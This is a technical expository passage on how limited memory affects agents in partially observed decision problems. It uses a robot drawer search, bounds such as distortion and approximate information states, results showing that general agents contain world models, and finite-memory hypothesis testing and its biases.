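When every observation can occur in every memory state, splitting labels until no more splits are necessary quickly finds the unique smallest version of a finite machine. Finding the smallest machine is harder when some observations can never occur. Suppose a robot must turn left if a bell rings in memory state A and right if it rings in state C, but the bell never rings in state B. The robot can merge B with A or with C, but it can't merge all three. With thousands of such choices, each merger rules out others, and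 finding the best combination is like colouring a map with as few colours as possible. A designer can avoid this difficulty by requiring a defined response even to impossible observations, but the resulting machine may be larger than necessary.

Another problem is that the one-step test uses the expected reward after every history, which an agent that is still learning doesn't know and can't work out by computing more. A robot that has only worked in blue rooms, for example, can't tell whether wall colour matters.

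The *frame problem* can be read as the problem of knowing what an agent can safely ignore. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969 as a problem in logic, which was how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Logicians have found workable solutions to that version. Philosophers took up the broader question of how an agent can tell what is relevant to a decision without first going through everything it knows. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* imagines a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb sit on the same wagon. One version of the robot works out the consequences of its plan, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Its successor has instructions to ignore whatever is irrelevant. It is still outside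 the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant implications in order to ignore them, when its bomb goes off.

An agent can forget by default, without first proving that what it forgets is irrelevant, and learn from the results. In a task that repeats often, a bad omission will show up as rewards that vary for no visible reason. But the agent may then be unable to find the cause, because it has discarded the evidence. If it kept no record of wall colours, it can't check whether its failures happened in blue rooms. Engineers usually avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a robot should track, which works as long as they know what its tasks will be.

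### What an agent with many goals must keep

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model of the world needs only the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent with many purposes may need to model a great deal. *General agents contain world models* makes this idea precise for knowledge of how the world responds to actions.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state in full and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, and for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible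 chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose pulling a handle opens a drawer nine times in ten, so P = 0.9, and take δ = 0.1. The error is at most about 0.045 for an agent competent up to depth 101, and at most about 0.0045 for one competent up to depth 10,001.

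The proof uses a series of bets to recover P, the probability that a pull opens the drawer. In each bet, the agent's first action commits it to one of two goals: that at most k of its next 100 pulls open the drawer, or that more than k do. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k increases. If it switches when k is around 90, P must be close to 0.9.

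This also explains why an agent with many goals can forget less. An agent that faces only one of these bets needs to know only whether P is above or below a threshold. For almost any k, it could treat a drawer that opens 85% of the time like one that opens 90% of the time, but at k = 87 it should bet differently on the two. Each further goal adds a threshold at a different value, so an agent with many goals can treat hardly any two values of P as the same.

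Even then, the agent can ignore rare events. If a drawer jams once in a thousand pulls, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a jam. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that treats jams as impossible. Agents that care only about the next step can ignore far more. A second theorem in the same work shows that such an agent can be optimal for all its goals even though its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

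The theorem requires an agent to be competent at every goal, which may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average. A more important limitation here is that the theorem assumes a fully observed world, in which an agent needs no memory of where it has looked. The theorem therefore shows that the agent must keep its knowledge of how drawers behave, but not that it must keep a record of which ones it has searched.

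Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to hidden states, proving a similar bound for agents that see only observations and may act at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The bound holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can do as well as possible by making the right first bet and then acting at random. It may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all.

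*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains a theorem that applies more directly to memory of particular events. Suppose a robot has glimpsed what looked like a key in drawer 3, and the key is there with probability 0.9. After another history, which ends with the same view, the probability is 0.1. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories and it must bet on whether the key is there, it wins half the time on average, however it bets. If its memory does distinguish them, it can win nine times in ten. A robot that merges the histories therefore loses 44% of its possible success, and any agent that loses less than that over such pairs must remember the difference.

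Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments look the same at some point that every good policy passes through, but no action is good there in both, then a nearly optimal agent must reach that point with different memories in each environment. They tested this in a small grid world with a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls were secretly swapped in half of the runs. A learner that saw only its current position and goal succeeded in 19% of trials, while one that also saw its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88%. When agents first reached the fork, their internal states did not show which controls were in force, since nothing had yet revealed it. When the agents with memory returned after trying one arm, a simple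 classifier could identify the controls from their internal states at least 97% of the time.

The success rates are weaker evidence than the classifier. Picking one direction at the fork and sticking to it would succeed half the time, so the 19% partly reflects a failure of training. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, reached only 78% even when the researchers told it which controls were in force.

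According to the same work, an agent with many goals can still forget the differences between two environments, however large, if the same actions are nearly optimal in both for every state and goal. Each new goal may require the agent to tell them apart, because the nearly optimal actions for that goal may differ between the two.

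## What it costs to forget something that matters

When a summary fails the one-step test, the agent may lose reward. How much it loses depends on what it has forgotten and how it acts. The drawer search is small enough that we can calculate the loss exactly.

### The cost of forgetting searched drawers

Suppose the key is equally likely to be in any of the six drawers, and the robot picks at random among the drawers it doesn't remember opening. With no memory, the robot has a 1/6 chance of finding the key each time it opens a drawer, so a search takes 6 openings on average.

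If the robot remembers only the last drawer it opened, its first opening still succeeds with probability 1/6. After a failure it chooses among five drawers, one of which holds the key, so each later opening succeeds with probability 1/5 and it needs five more on average. The first opening fails five times in six, which gives

1 + 5/6 × 5 ≈ 5.17.

If the robot remembers the last two drawers it opened, it needs a second opening with probability 5/6 and a third with probability 4/6. From the third on, each opening succeeds with probability 1/4, so the average number of openings is 1 + 5/6 + 4/6 × 4 = 4.5. The same reasoning gives 4.0 for a robot that remembers the last three drawers and 3.5 for one that remembers them all. If the robot remembers the last k drawers, the average is 6 − k(11 − k)/12, for k up to 5. Remembering the first drawer lowers the average by 0.83, while adding the fifth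 lowers it by only 0.17.

Poor memory also makes very long searches possible. A robot with no memory needs more than 12 openings in 11% of searches. If it remembers the last three drawers, that falls to 1.3%, and if it remembers every drawer, it never needs more than six.

These figures change under a different policy. If the robot remembers only the last drawer it opened but always opens the next one in order, it is equally likely to find the key on any of the first six openings. It needs 3.5 openings on average, the same as with full memory.

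| What the robot remembers | Which drawer it opens next | Agent states | Average openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any, at random | 1 | 6 |
| Which cabinet comes next | Any in that cabinet, at random | 2 | 5.5 |
| The last drawer | Any other, at random | 7 | 5.17 |
| The last two drawers | Any other, at random | 37 | 4.5 |
| The last three drawers | Any other, at random | 157 | 4.0 |
| Every searched drawer | Any other, at random | 64 | 3.5 |
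| The last drawer | The next in order | 7 | 3.5 |

A robot that remembers the last three drawers needs more than twice as many states as one that marks all six, and it still searches worse. It has to store the order of its recent openings to know which one to drop next, and that order gives no information about where the key is. The one-bit robot, which alternates between the two cabinets of three drawers, gets some benefit from very little memory.

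So a designer has to choose the memory and the policy together. A designer who had already settled on random search would conclude that remembering the last drawer saves 0.83 of an opening, when it can save 2.5. A robot that searches at random while it learns, and stores only the last drawer, can make the same mistake. It will find that after drawer 1 the other five are equally good, so its estimates won't favor any order. This happens because, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) explain in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, the agent's behavior while learning determines how often each of its merged histories occurs, and so what values it learns for them.

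They also show that the usual method of working backwards from the end no longer finds the best policy when the agent state leaves out something relevant. The problem becomes one of decentralised control, as when several controllers act on different information, even though there is only one agent. A policy that changes with time can then beat any fixed one. For example, a robot with a clock but no memory could open drawer 1 in the first minute, drawer 2 in the second, and so on, and would also average 3.5 openings.

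The last drawer's number records the whole search only while the robot opens the drawers in order. Suppose it has found drawers 1 and 2 empty when someone asks it to put a spoon in drawer 5, where it sees no key. Its memory now holds "5", so it goes on to drawer 6 and, if the key isn't there, starts again at 1. From then on, it needs 3.33 openings on average to find the key, while a robot with six marks needs 2.

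A drawer that sticks causes a different problem. If drawer 3 won't open and the robot keeps "2" as the last drawer it opened, it will pull at drawer 3 forever. If it records "3" and moves on, it will reach drawer 6 with no record that it never looked inside drawer 3.

### Distortion

Larger problems have too many policies and memories to list, so researchers look for limits on the loss. One approach compares the reward the agent can expect after each of the histories it merges. Let Q*(h, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a after history h and then acts as well as full memory would allow. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is below 1. The planning horizon is τ = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps when γ = 0.95.

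For each agent state and action, take the highest and lowest values of Q* among the histories merged in that state. The *distortion* is the largest gap between them. Dong and colleagues use the largest distortion at any horizon of τ or more, which they write Δ̄_τ. They prove that their learning agent's average reward per step eventually falls short of the best possible by at most

4 × Δ̄_τ.

Here τ is the averaging time of the best policy that the agent's situational states allow, roughly how long that policy takes to show its long-run average reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In some environments, even the best such policy loses at least Δ̄_τ per step, so no general result could replace the 4 with a number below 1. The losses of some older planning methods can approach τ × Δ̄_τ, which is 100 times the distortion when the averaging time is 100 steps.

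To fill in its table of values, the agent gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried and plans further ahead as it gathers data. If the distortion is zero, its total shortfall over T steps grows no faster than

(√(nA) + τ) × T^(4/5) + nA × T^(1/5) + τ⁵,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of situational states and A the number of actions. Nothing in this formula measures the complexity of the environment. An agent that browses the web could learn as fast as one that runs a service station, if the three quantities were the same for both.

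The guarantee has three limitations. The shortfall per step shrinks like T^(−1/5), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many steps. The guarantee also still depends on the environment's complexity through the distortion, because a small table is likely to merge histories with very different prospects when the world is complicated. Finally, the result assumes a fixed rule for updating the situational state, but some modern agents, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn that rule as they go.

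The drawers show how loose the limit can be. Suppose someone hides the key afresh after each success, and each success earns 1. With full memory, the robot earns 1 every 3.5 openings, or 2/7 per opening. Now take two histories that both end with drawer 1:

- The robot has searched every drawer except drawer 2. Opening drawer 2 earns 1 in a single opening, which is 5/7 more than the average rate.
- The robot has searched only drawers 2 and 1. Opening drawer 2 again wastes an opening, and the other four drawers then take 2.5 on average. That makes 3.5 openings for a reward of 1, exactly the average rate.

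A robot that remembers only the last drawer merges these histories, so over long horizons its distortion is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 2.9 per opening, ten times what the robot could earn with perfect memory. Yet a robot with the same memory loses nothing if it searches the drawers in order. Distortion covers every possible history, including these two, which a robot searching in order never produces.

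### Summaries that are nearly good enough

An agent usually doesn't know the best possible values, which makes distortion hard to use. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, relax the one-step test instead. Their *approximate information state* is a summary that comes close to passing it. A small model goes with the summary and predicts, for each summary and action, the next reward and the next summary. It can make two kinds of error:

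- ε is the most by which the predicted reward differs from the reward to expect given the full history.
- δ is the most by which the predicted probability of any set of next summaries differs from its probability given the full history.

As Sinha and Mahajan present the result, an agent that plans with the small model loses at most

2 × (ε + γ × δ × D) ÷ (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward. D is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the model gives to any summary. This is the version for one common way of measuring differences between probabilities.

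In the formula, dividing by 1 − γ adds up the reward error ε, which can recur at every step. An error of δ in the next summary can make the agent shift a probability of δ from the worst summary to the best, which distorts its estimate by up to δ × D. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the errors can make a bad action look better and a good one look worse at the same time.

Suppose drawers in blue rooms jam on 2% of pulls, and drawers elsewhere never do. The robot sees the walls only as it enters, then forgets their colour and assumes that 1% of pulls fail in every room. By the one-step test, the colour matters, because it changes the chance of finding the key. Both ε and δ are at most 0.01. If finding the key earns 1 and ends the task, D is at most 1. With γ = 0.95, the robot can lose at most

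2 × (0.01 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 1) ÷ 0.05 = 0.78.

The robot loses nothing, because the best action in either kind of room is to pull a drawer it has not yet looked into. A perfect search is worth about 0.88, and the bound allows the robot to lose nearly all of that. The bound is so loose here because it limits errors in prediction, many of which never change a decision.

This approach is useful in practice because an agent can estimate both errors from experience and train its summary to reduce them. Sinha and Mahajan describe learners that use a recurrent network as the update rule and add a penalty for the two errors to the usual training objective. Among the small grid worlds tested, the penalty clearly improved results in the larger ones. It made no measurable difference in another type of learner, where one component could see the full environment state during training.

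A limit on the average loss may not be enough when a single failure is serious. The robot that remembers the last three drawers needs only half an opening more than the ideal on average, but there is no limit to how long one of its searches might last. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, replace probabilities with sets of possible events and limit the worst-case loss. Dave, Faros and colleagues (2023), in *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon*, extend this to tasks that never end.

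### Remembering only the recent past

The simplest memory is a window of the last N observations and actions. Many game-playing agents, for example, see only the last few screen images. A window works well if older information has little bearing on the present. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) reviews results that make this precise.

If two observers start with different beliefs about the world but their beliefs converge as they receive the same observations, their starting beliefs eventually hardly matter. An agent can then replace everything before its window of recent observations with a fixed guess and still work out a nearly correct belief from the window alone.

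The speed at which the beliefs draw together depends on two overlaps, each between 0 and 1. Let m be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two environment states, whatever the action. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the present one, and 0 if some pair of states leads to entirely different places. Let q be the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. Then define

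α = (1 − m) × (2 − q).

If α is below 1, the expected difference between the two beliefs after N steps is at most 2αᴺ. From this it follows that an agent with a window of N steps loses at most

4 × C × αᴺ ÷ (1 − γ)²

on average, where C is the largest cost of a single step. Each extra step in the window multiplies this limit by α.

Take a version of the tiger problem in which the agent hears a sound at every step, correct 85% of the time, and the tiger changes sides with probability 0.3 between steps. Here m = 0.6 and q = 0.3, so α = 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68. If C is 1 and γ is 0.95, the total cost cannot exceed 20. The formula gives no useful limit on the loss for windows shorter than 12 steps, and it guarantees a loss of at most 1% of that maximum only when the window reaches 24 steps. But old sounds lose their value much faster than those window lengths suggest. If the agent had heard only one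 sound, five steps ago, the probability that the tiger is now on the side the sound indicated would be just 0.504.

If the tiger changes sides only one time in ten, α is 1.36 and the formula guarantees nothing, although the influence of old sounds still fades. The formula also gives a worse result when observations are more informative, because q is then smaller. Kara and Yüksel include other conditions that help in some of these cases. One ensures that beliefs draw together when observations reveal enough about the state, but it gives no rate.

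In the original tiger problem, the tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door, so an early sound is as informative as a recent one. No finite window can exactly reproduce the five-valued counter. Suppose the window contains left, right, left, right, left, left. If these were the only sounds, the agent has heard "left" twice more than "right" and should open the right-hand door. If there was another "right" just before them, the lead is only one and the agent should keep listening. A longer run of alternating sounds creates the same ambiguity for any longer window. But the agent is still listening after ten sounds in only about one game in 900, so a ten-sound window loses very little.

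The drawer search has no such regular fading either, since an empty drawer stays empty until someone moves the key. A window would have to cover the whole search, which can last up to 4,500 control steps. Kara and Yüksel's results suggest using a short window for a robot that balances a pole and a stored record for one that looks for a key.

### Lost reward and stored bits

All these limits start from a given summary. Claude Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* starts from a budget. It relates the number of bits that someone stores or sends to the error they have to accept, as *Memory Is Communication* (2026) puts it. Let X be the original, X̂ the stored version and d(X, X̂) the error. The minimum rate for an average error of at most D is

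R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̂) for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the stored version carries about the original. *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) gives the standard example of a bell-shaped quantity with squared error, for which R(D) = ½ log(σ²/D), where σ² is the variance. Each extra bit divides the error by four.

For an agent, X is the history and X̂ is its agent state. The important change is to measure d in lost reward. A compressed video that blurs the walls and one that blurs the handle of drawer 4 may differ equally from the original, but only the blurred handle reduces the robot's reward. The agent can also use fewer bits for whatever it will see anyway. *Memory Is Communication* refers to a related 1976 result by Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv on how information the receiver already has reduces the number of bits the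 sender needs.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (May 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that answer questions about long conversations. When the agent answers, it sees only the question and one of K memory states, not the conversation history. The loss is the value of the best answer given the full history minus the value of the answer the agent chooses.

For a given question, several histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε exactly when some single action is within ε of the best for each of them. Every pair of histories may have such an action even when the whole group has none. Suppose two keys are in drawers 1 and 2 after one history, 2 and 3 after another, and 1 and 3 after a third. Any two of these histories have a drawer in common that contains a key, but no drawer contains a key after all three.

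The smallest worst-case loss for each K forms a frontier between memory and reward. Deciding whether K states can achieve a given loss is NP-complete, so a learner called DeMem looks for a good grouping without guaranteeing the best one. It separates two histories only when the data show, with high confidence, that they need different actions. Over T questions, its total loss has three parts: T times the worst loss its grouping may cause, a loss from learning of about √(AKT) for A possible actions, and the loss from testing which histories conflict. No learner with K states can guarantee a total loss below T times the frontier loss plus a learning loss of the same order.

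Testing can require an enormous number of trials. With 1,000 combinations of history and question, ten actions, a million rounds, a 5% chance of error and a resolution of 0.1 in reward, the formula requires about 33,000 trials of each action in each combination. A real conversation happens only once, so the tests with language models instead used a check for conflicts among a few candidate answers, to which the guarantee does not directly apply.

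DeMem had the lowest loss of any method with limited memory in an artificial task where similar descriptions often called for different actions. The main practical test was LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both answered the questions and judged the answers. In a separate check, the judges agreed with a human majority 91% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, DeMem scored 0.911, against 0.888 for Mnemis, the next best system, and 0.637 for ordinary retrieval of similar passages. With GPT-4.1-mini, DeMem scored 0.920 and Mnemis 0.906. Scores varied by about 0.04 between runs, so these results are only weak evidence that DeMem is better than Mnemis, but its lead over retrieval is large.

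The same work supports its main idea more directly by measuring whether similarity of description predicts which pieces of evidence can share a memory state. Similarity predicted this barely better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.10. With the same budget, retrieval by description recovered 66% of the evidence needed for the answers, while DeMem recovered 83%.

GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.681 when it received the whole conversation. An ideal reader could never do worse with more text, because it could ignore the extra. The shortfall therefore reflects how well this model reads, which the theory does not cover.

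The set-up is easier than the drawer search in two ways. First, DeMem chooses the memory state after it has seen the question, so the full history has to stay in storage until then. The budget limits what the agent consults when it answers. An agent that must delete records before it knows the question faces a harder problem. Second, each question stands alone, so histories can share a memory state if the same action is good for all of them now. That isn't enough in the drawer search, because the robot still has later drawers to choose.

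### What an agent must know to use the bounds

An agent would need the best possible value of every action after every history to calculate its distortion, and with those values it could just choose the best action each time. Distortion is more useful to a designer, who may be able to show that it is small without knowing those values. For example, if two histories can differ in value by at most one wasted opening, the designer can work out how much value that opening loses.

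The errors of an approximate information state are easier to estimate, but the bound requires limits on those errors that hold for every history, or at least for every history at a given step. Training gives only average errors over the histories that occurred. A robot could predict almost perfectly over 10,000 searches and still be badly wrong the first time a drawer sticks.

Calculating α for a window requires the probabilities of state changes and observations. Kara and Yüksel show that an agent can learn a policy from its windows without knowing these probabilities, as long as it explores enough and every observation is possible in every state. But without some knowledge of them, it can't tell how long the window needs to be. Rounding off a full belief state instead works under weaker conditions, but the agent then needs the probabilities at every step to update the belief.

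Even loose bounds show which changes are likely to help. For example, the formula for approximate information states implies that an agent planning 200 steps ahead may need predictions at least ten times as accurate as one planning 20 steps ahead to get the same guarantee. To measure how much forgetting something reduces an agent's reward in a particular task, an engineer can run the agent with and without that memory and compare the rewards. About a hundred searches with each kind of memory would be enough to detect the difference between 5.17 openings and 3.5. The comparison requires a version of the agent that remembers more, and it covers only the situations that come up in the trials.

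## How limited memory changes choices and beliefs

An agent with too little memory may repeat a failed action forever or ignore good evidence, even when it makes the best possible use of the memory it has. Measuring lost reward doesn't show these behaviors.

### Loops, dice and clocks

A memoryless robot facing six identical shut drawers opens the same drawer every time unless it chooses at random. If that drawer is empty, the robot keeps opening it forever, because it sees the same thing after each failure as it did before. Choosing at random lets it eventually try the other drawers.

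*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, gives an example with two environment states that look the same to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward and moves the world to the other state, while the other action brings an equal penalty and leaves the state unchanged. The action rewarded in one state is penalized in the other. If the reward is 1 and each step counts 10% less than the one before, an agent that could see the state would earn 10 in total.

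- If the agent always takes the same action, it earns 1 at best and then loses 1 at every later step, which makes −8.
- If it tosses a fair coin at every step, it breaks even on average.
- If it alternates between the actions, it loses 1 at worst and then earns 1 at every later step, which makes 8.

The alternating agent never finds out which state it is in. It only has to remember its last action, which takes one bit.

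Random choices can help an agent that has no clock, because they substitute for knowing which step it is on. Suppose an agent rolls all its dice before it starts and writes down the results. It then has a fixed schedule, with an action for each agent state at each step. The value of the random policy is the average value of all such schedules, so at least one schedule is as good as the random policy, and an agent with a clock could follow it. Sinha and Mahajan prove that randomness adds nothing once a policy may change with time. Without a clock, the odds may need careful tuning. In one of their examples, which has three environment states and no useful observations, the best policy takes one action about 39% of the time and the other about 61%.

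A clock also takes up memory if the agent has to keep it itself, since a clock with L values multiplies the number of agent states by L. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) measured how much such a clock helps an agent moving along an endless row of positions. At each position, one of two actions is right. The right action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong action loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The same action is right at almost every position, but the other is right at a few positions that lie further and further apart. The agent sees only the colour of its position, which isn't enough to tell it which action is right.

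A perfect run is again worth 10. The best fixed policy without a clock makes a mistake at every third step and earns 4.02. A clock with three values raises this to 7.48, one with five values to 8.81, and one with nine to 9.61. But a clock with four values earns only 6.18, because a cycle of four steps can't reproduce a cycle of three. No finite clock earns 10, because the right sequence of actions never settles into a repeating pattern.

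Memoryless policies do fairly well in many problems, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Treating different situations as the same distorts what an agent learns. Suppose two corridors end at doors that look alike, and only the left door has a key behind it. A learner that judges each observation by the one that follows will value the two corridors equally, because both lead to the same view of a door. Singh and colleagues use an example like this to show that a standard learning method settles on the wrong values. They also show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting observation, because a policy change that helps in one situation can hurt in another that looks the same.

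### The lowest error a small memory allows

A small memory also limits what an agent can learn, however long it watches. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. An agent that can count every toss will eventually be almost certain which coin it has. Now suppose the agent has only m memory states, each with a guess attached, and its rule for moving between them can involve chance.

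Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how low the long-run error can go. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the limit is

1 ÷ (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

Here γ measures how far apart the hypotheses can pull on a single observation. To find it, take the ratio of an observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and divide the largest such ratio by the smallest. If one coin gives heads with probability p and the other with probability q = 1 − p, the largest ratio is p/q and the smallest is q/p, so γ = (p/q)² and the limit becomes

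1 ÷ (1 + (p/q)^(m−1)).

For p = 0.6, p/q is 1.5. The lowest possible error with two memory states is 40%, which is no better than guessing from the latest toss. It falls to 31% with three states, 16.5% with five and 2.5% with ten.

A counter with sticky ends comes close to this limit. A five-state version moves up one state after heads and down one after tails. It guesses the 60% coin in state 5 and the 40% coin in state 1. When it is in an end state and a toss points the other way, it leaves with only a small probability. The table gives the long-run error for different values of this probability, for a machine that starts in the middle state.

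| Chance of leaving an end state after a contrary toss | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary counter) | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.7% |
| Almost 0 | 16.5% |
| Exactly 0 | 30.8% |

In the long run, the machine crosses between any two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. With the 60% coin, it therefore spends 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 times as long in state 5 as in state 1. The chance of leaving an end state doesn't affect this ratio, because it applies at both ends and cancels out. It only affects how long the machine spends in the three middle states, where its guesses are poor, so the machine should leave the ends rarely. But if it never leaves, it stays at whichever end it reaches first. A lead of two tosses is enough to take it there, and it does no better than a machine with three states.

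But a machine that rarely leaves its end states is slow to correct a mistake. When the chance of leaving is 0.01, a machine in the wrong end state takes about 400 tosses on average to reach the right one.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline why no machine can beat the limit. For each memory state, they compare the share of time the machine spends there with one coin and with the other, and they sort the states by this ratio. Any toss result is at most 1.5 times as likely with one coin as with the other. In the long run, with either coin, the machine must cross from lower to higher states as often as it crosses back, so the ratio can grow by a factor of at most 1.5² = 2.25 from one state to the next. Over the four steps between five states, it can grow by a factor of at most 25.6. To be right nine times in ten with either coin, the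 machine would need a ratio of at least 9 in some states and at most 1/9 in others, a total factor of at least 81.

A more obvious method than the sticky counter is to count heads over a fixed number of tosses. Going by the majority of 23 tosses gives an error of 16.4%, about the same as the five-state machine. But the agent has to track both the number of tosses and the number of heads, which can take up to 300 states. Berg and colleagues point out that when observations are plentiful, waiting for rare, informative events is better than adding up every observation.

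The limit disappears if the agent has a clock that doesn't count as memory. Thomas Cover found a method with four memory states whose error falls to zero, and a later version needs only three. The agent divides the tosses into blocks and looks for an unbroken run of heads in one block, tails in the next, and so on. It changes its guess only if the run is complete, and the required length grows slowly. For our coins, the i-th pair of blocks could require runs of about log₂ i tosses. With the 60% coin, the chance of a complete run is then about i^−0.74 for heads and i^−1.32 for tails. Over all blocks, the chances for heads add up to infinity and those for tails to a finite number, so the agent eventually sees its last complete run of tails but keeps seeing complete runs of heads. But the agent has to know which block it is in, and the block number grows without limit, so Berg and colleagues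 count the clock as part of the memory.

The sticky counter also needs a source of chance. Hellman and Cover (1971) show in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states, there is a problem on which a deterministic machine with that many states does little better than guessing, while a randomized machine with two states is almost always right. Hellman (1972) shows in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomization. The results are consistent because that number depends on the problem. A deterministic machine can still be slow to change its answer, for example by waiting for a long run of tails, but it needs states to count the run.

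Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, consider an opponent who watches the machine's memory and chooses the odds of each observation within set limits. In general, one extra memory state is enough to make up for such an opponent. Suppose the opponent can set the chance of heads from 60% to 80% under one hypothesis, and from 20% to 40% under the other. By their result, the lowest error with five states is still 16.5%, the same as for two fixed coins.

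### How a small memory produces biases

The economist Andrea Wilson used this kind of machine to explain how people handle evidence. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson 2014), an agent receives one signal after another about a fixed fact, and each round there is a small chance that it has to decide immediately. A working paper with the same title (Wilson 2003) describes the simplest case, in which the fact is equally likely to be H or L and each signal has the same probability of being right. The agent earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise.

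If the agent expects to wait a long time, the best machine is the sticky counter, started in the middle. Its chance of leaving an end state should be small, but much larger than the chance that the process stops in a given round, so that the agent will probably have time to correct a mistake. Wilson also proves that following this rule is the agent's best choice at every point, given the belief that goes with its memory state. This result depends on the constant chance of stopping, which makes every round alike. If the agent knew when the process would end, it might work out something about the time left and want to change its rule.

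With five memory states and signals that are right 60% of the time, the probability of H in states 1 to 5 is 16.5%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 83.5%. Several biases follow from these numbers.

The first signal moves the agent's belief too far. A single H signal justifies a belief of 60%, but it takes the agent from state 3 to state 4, where its belief is 69%, the level that two H signals would justify. This belief is right on average across all the agent's time in state 4, because the agent has often come down from state 5 after seeing a good deal of evidence for H. It is too strong only when the agent has just started, and the agent can't tell that case from the others.

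After a lot of evidence, the agent is not confident enough. Ten more H signals than L signals justify a belief of 98%, but its belief cannot go above 83.5%. Wilson links this pattern to experiments in which people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to tell European handwriting from American, a nearly impossible task, people were right 51% of the time but were much more confident than that.

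The order of the evidence matters too. Two H signals take the agent to state 5, where it will probably ignore two L signals that follow. The same four signals in reverse order will probably leave it in state 1. An agent that remembered all four would return to 50% in either case. Over a very long period, though, the agent eventually leaves any end state, the effect of its first signals fades, and its latest signals have the most influence.

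Two agents can also draw further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one starts in state 2, leaning towards L, and the other in state 4, leaning towards H. Both receive the signals L, H, H, L. The first L moves the first agent to state 1, where it probably stays. The second agent moves down to 3, up to 4 and 5, and then probably ignores the last L. If so, the first agent's belief in H falls from 31% to 16.5% and the second's rises from 69% to 83.5%, although the evidence favours neither side. Two H signals and two L signals can arrive in six orders. If we ignore the rare exits from the end states, both agents become more extreme in two of these orders, and only one does in the other four.

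Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same studies on whether it deters crime. Nearly everyone became more convinced of their original view. Wilson's model produces the same result, but perhaps for a different reason. Its agents always recognise which side a study supports but fail to act on it, whereas Lord and colleagues concluded that people interpret evidence in a way that protects their beliefs.

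### Why an agent may ignore weak evidence

When signals differ in strength, the best machine ignores all but the strongest signal in each direction, provided the agent expects to wait long enough before deciding. Suppose most signals are right 60% of the time, but one in a hundred comes from a source that is right 90% of the time, and the agent can tell them apart. If a five-state agent uses only the better source, its error can fall to 1/(1 + 9⁴), or about 0.015%, compared with 16.5% if it uses only the ordinary signals. The agent has only four steps between its end states, so each step should stand for as much evidence as possible. It therefore does best to discard 99% of the signals, even though they are all informative. If it might have to decide soon, it should use the weaker signals too.

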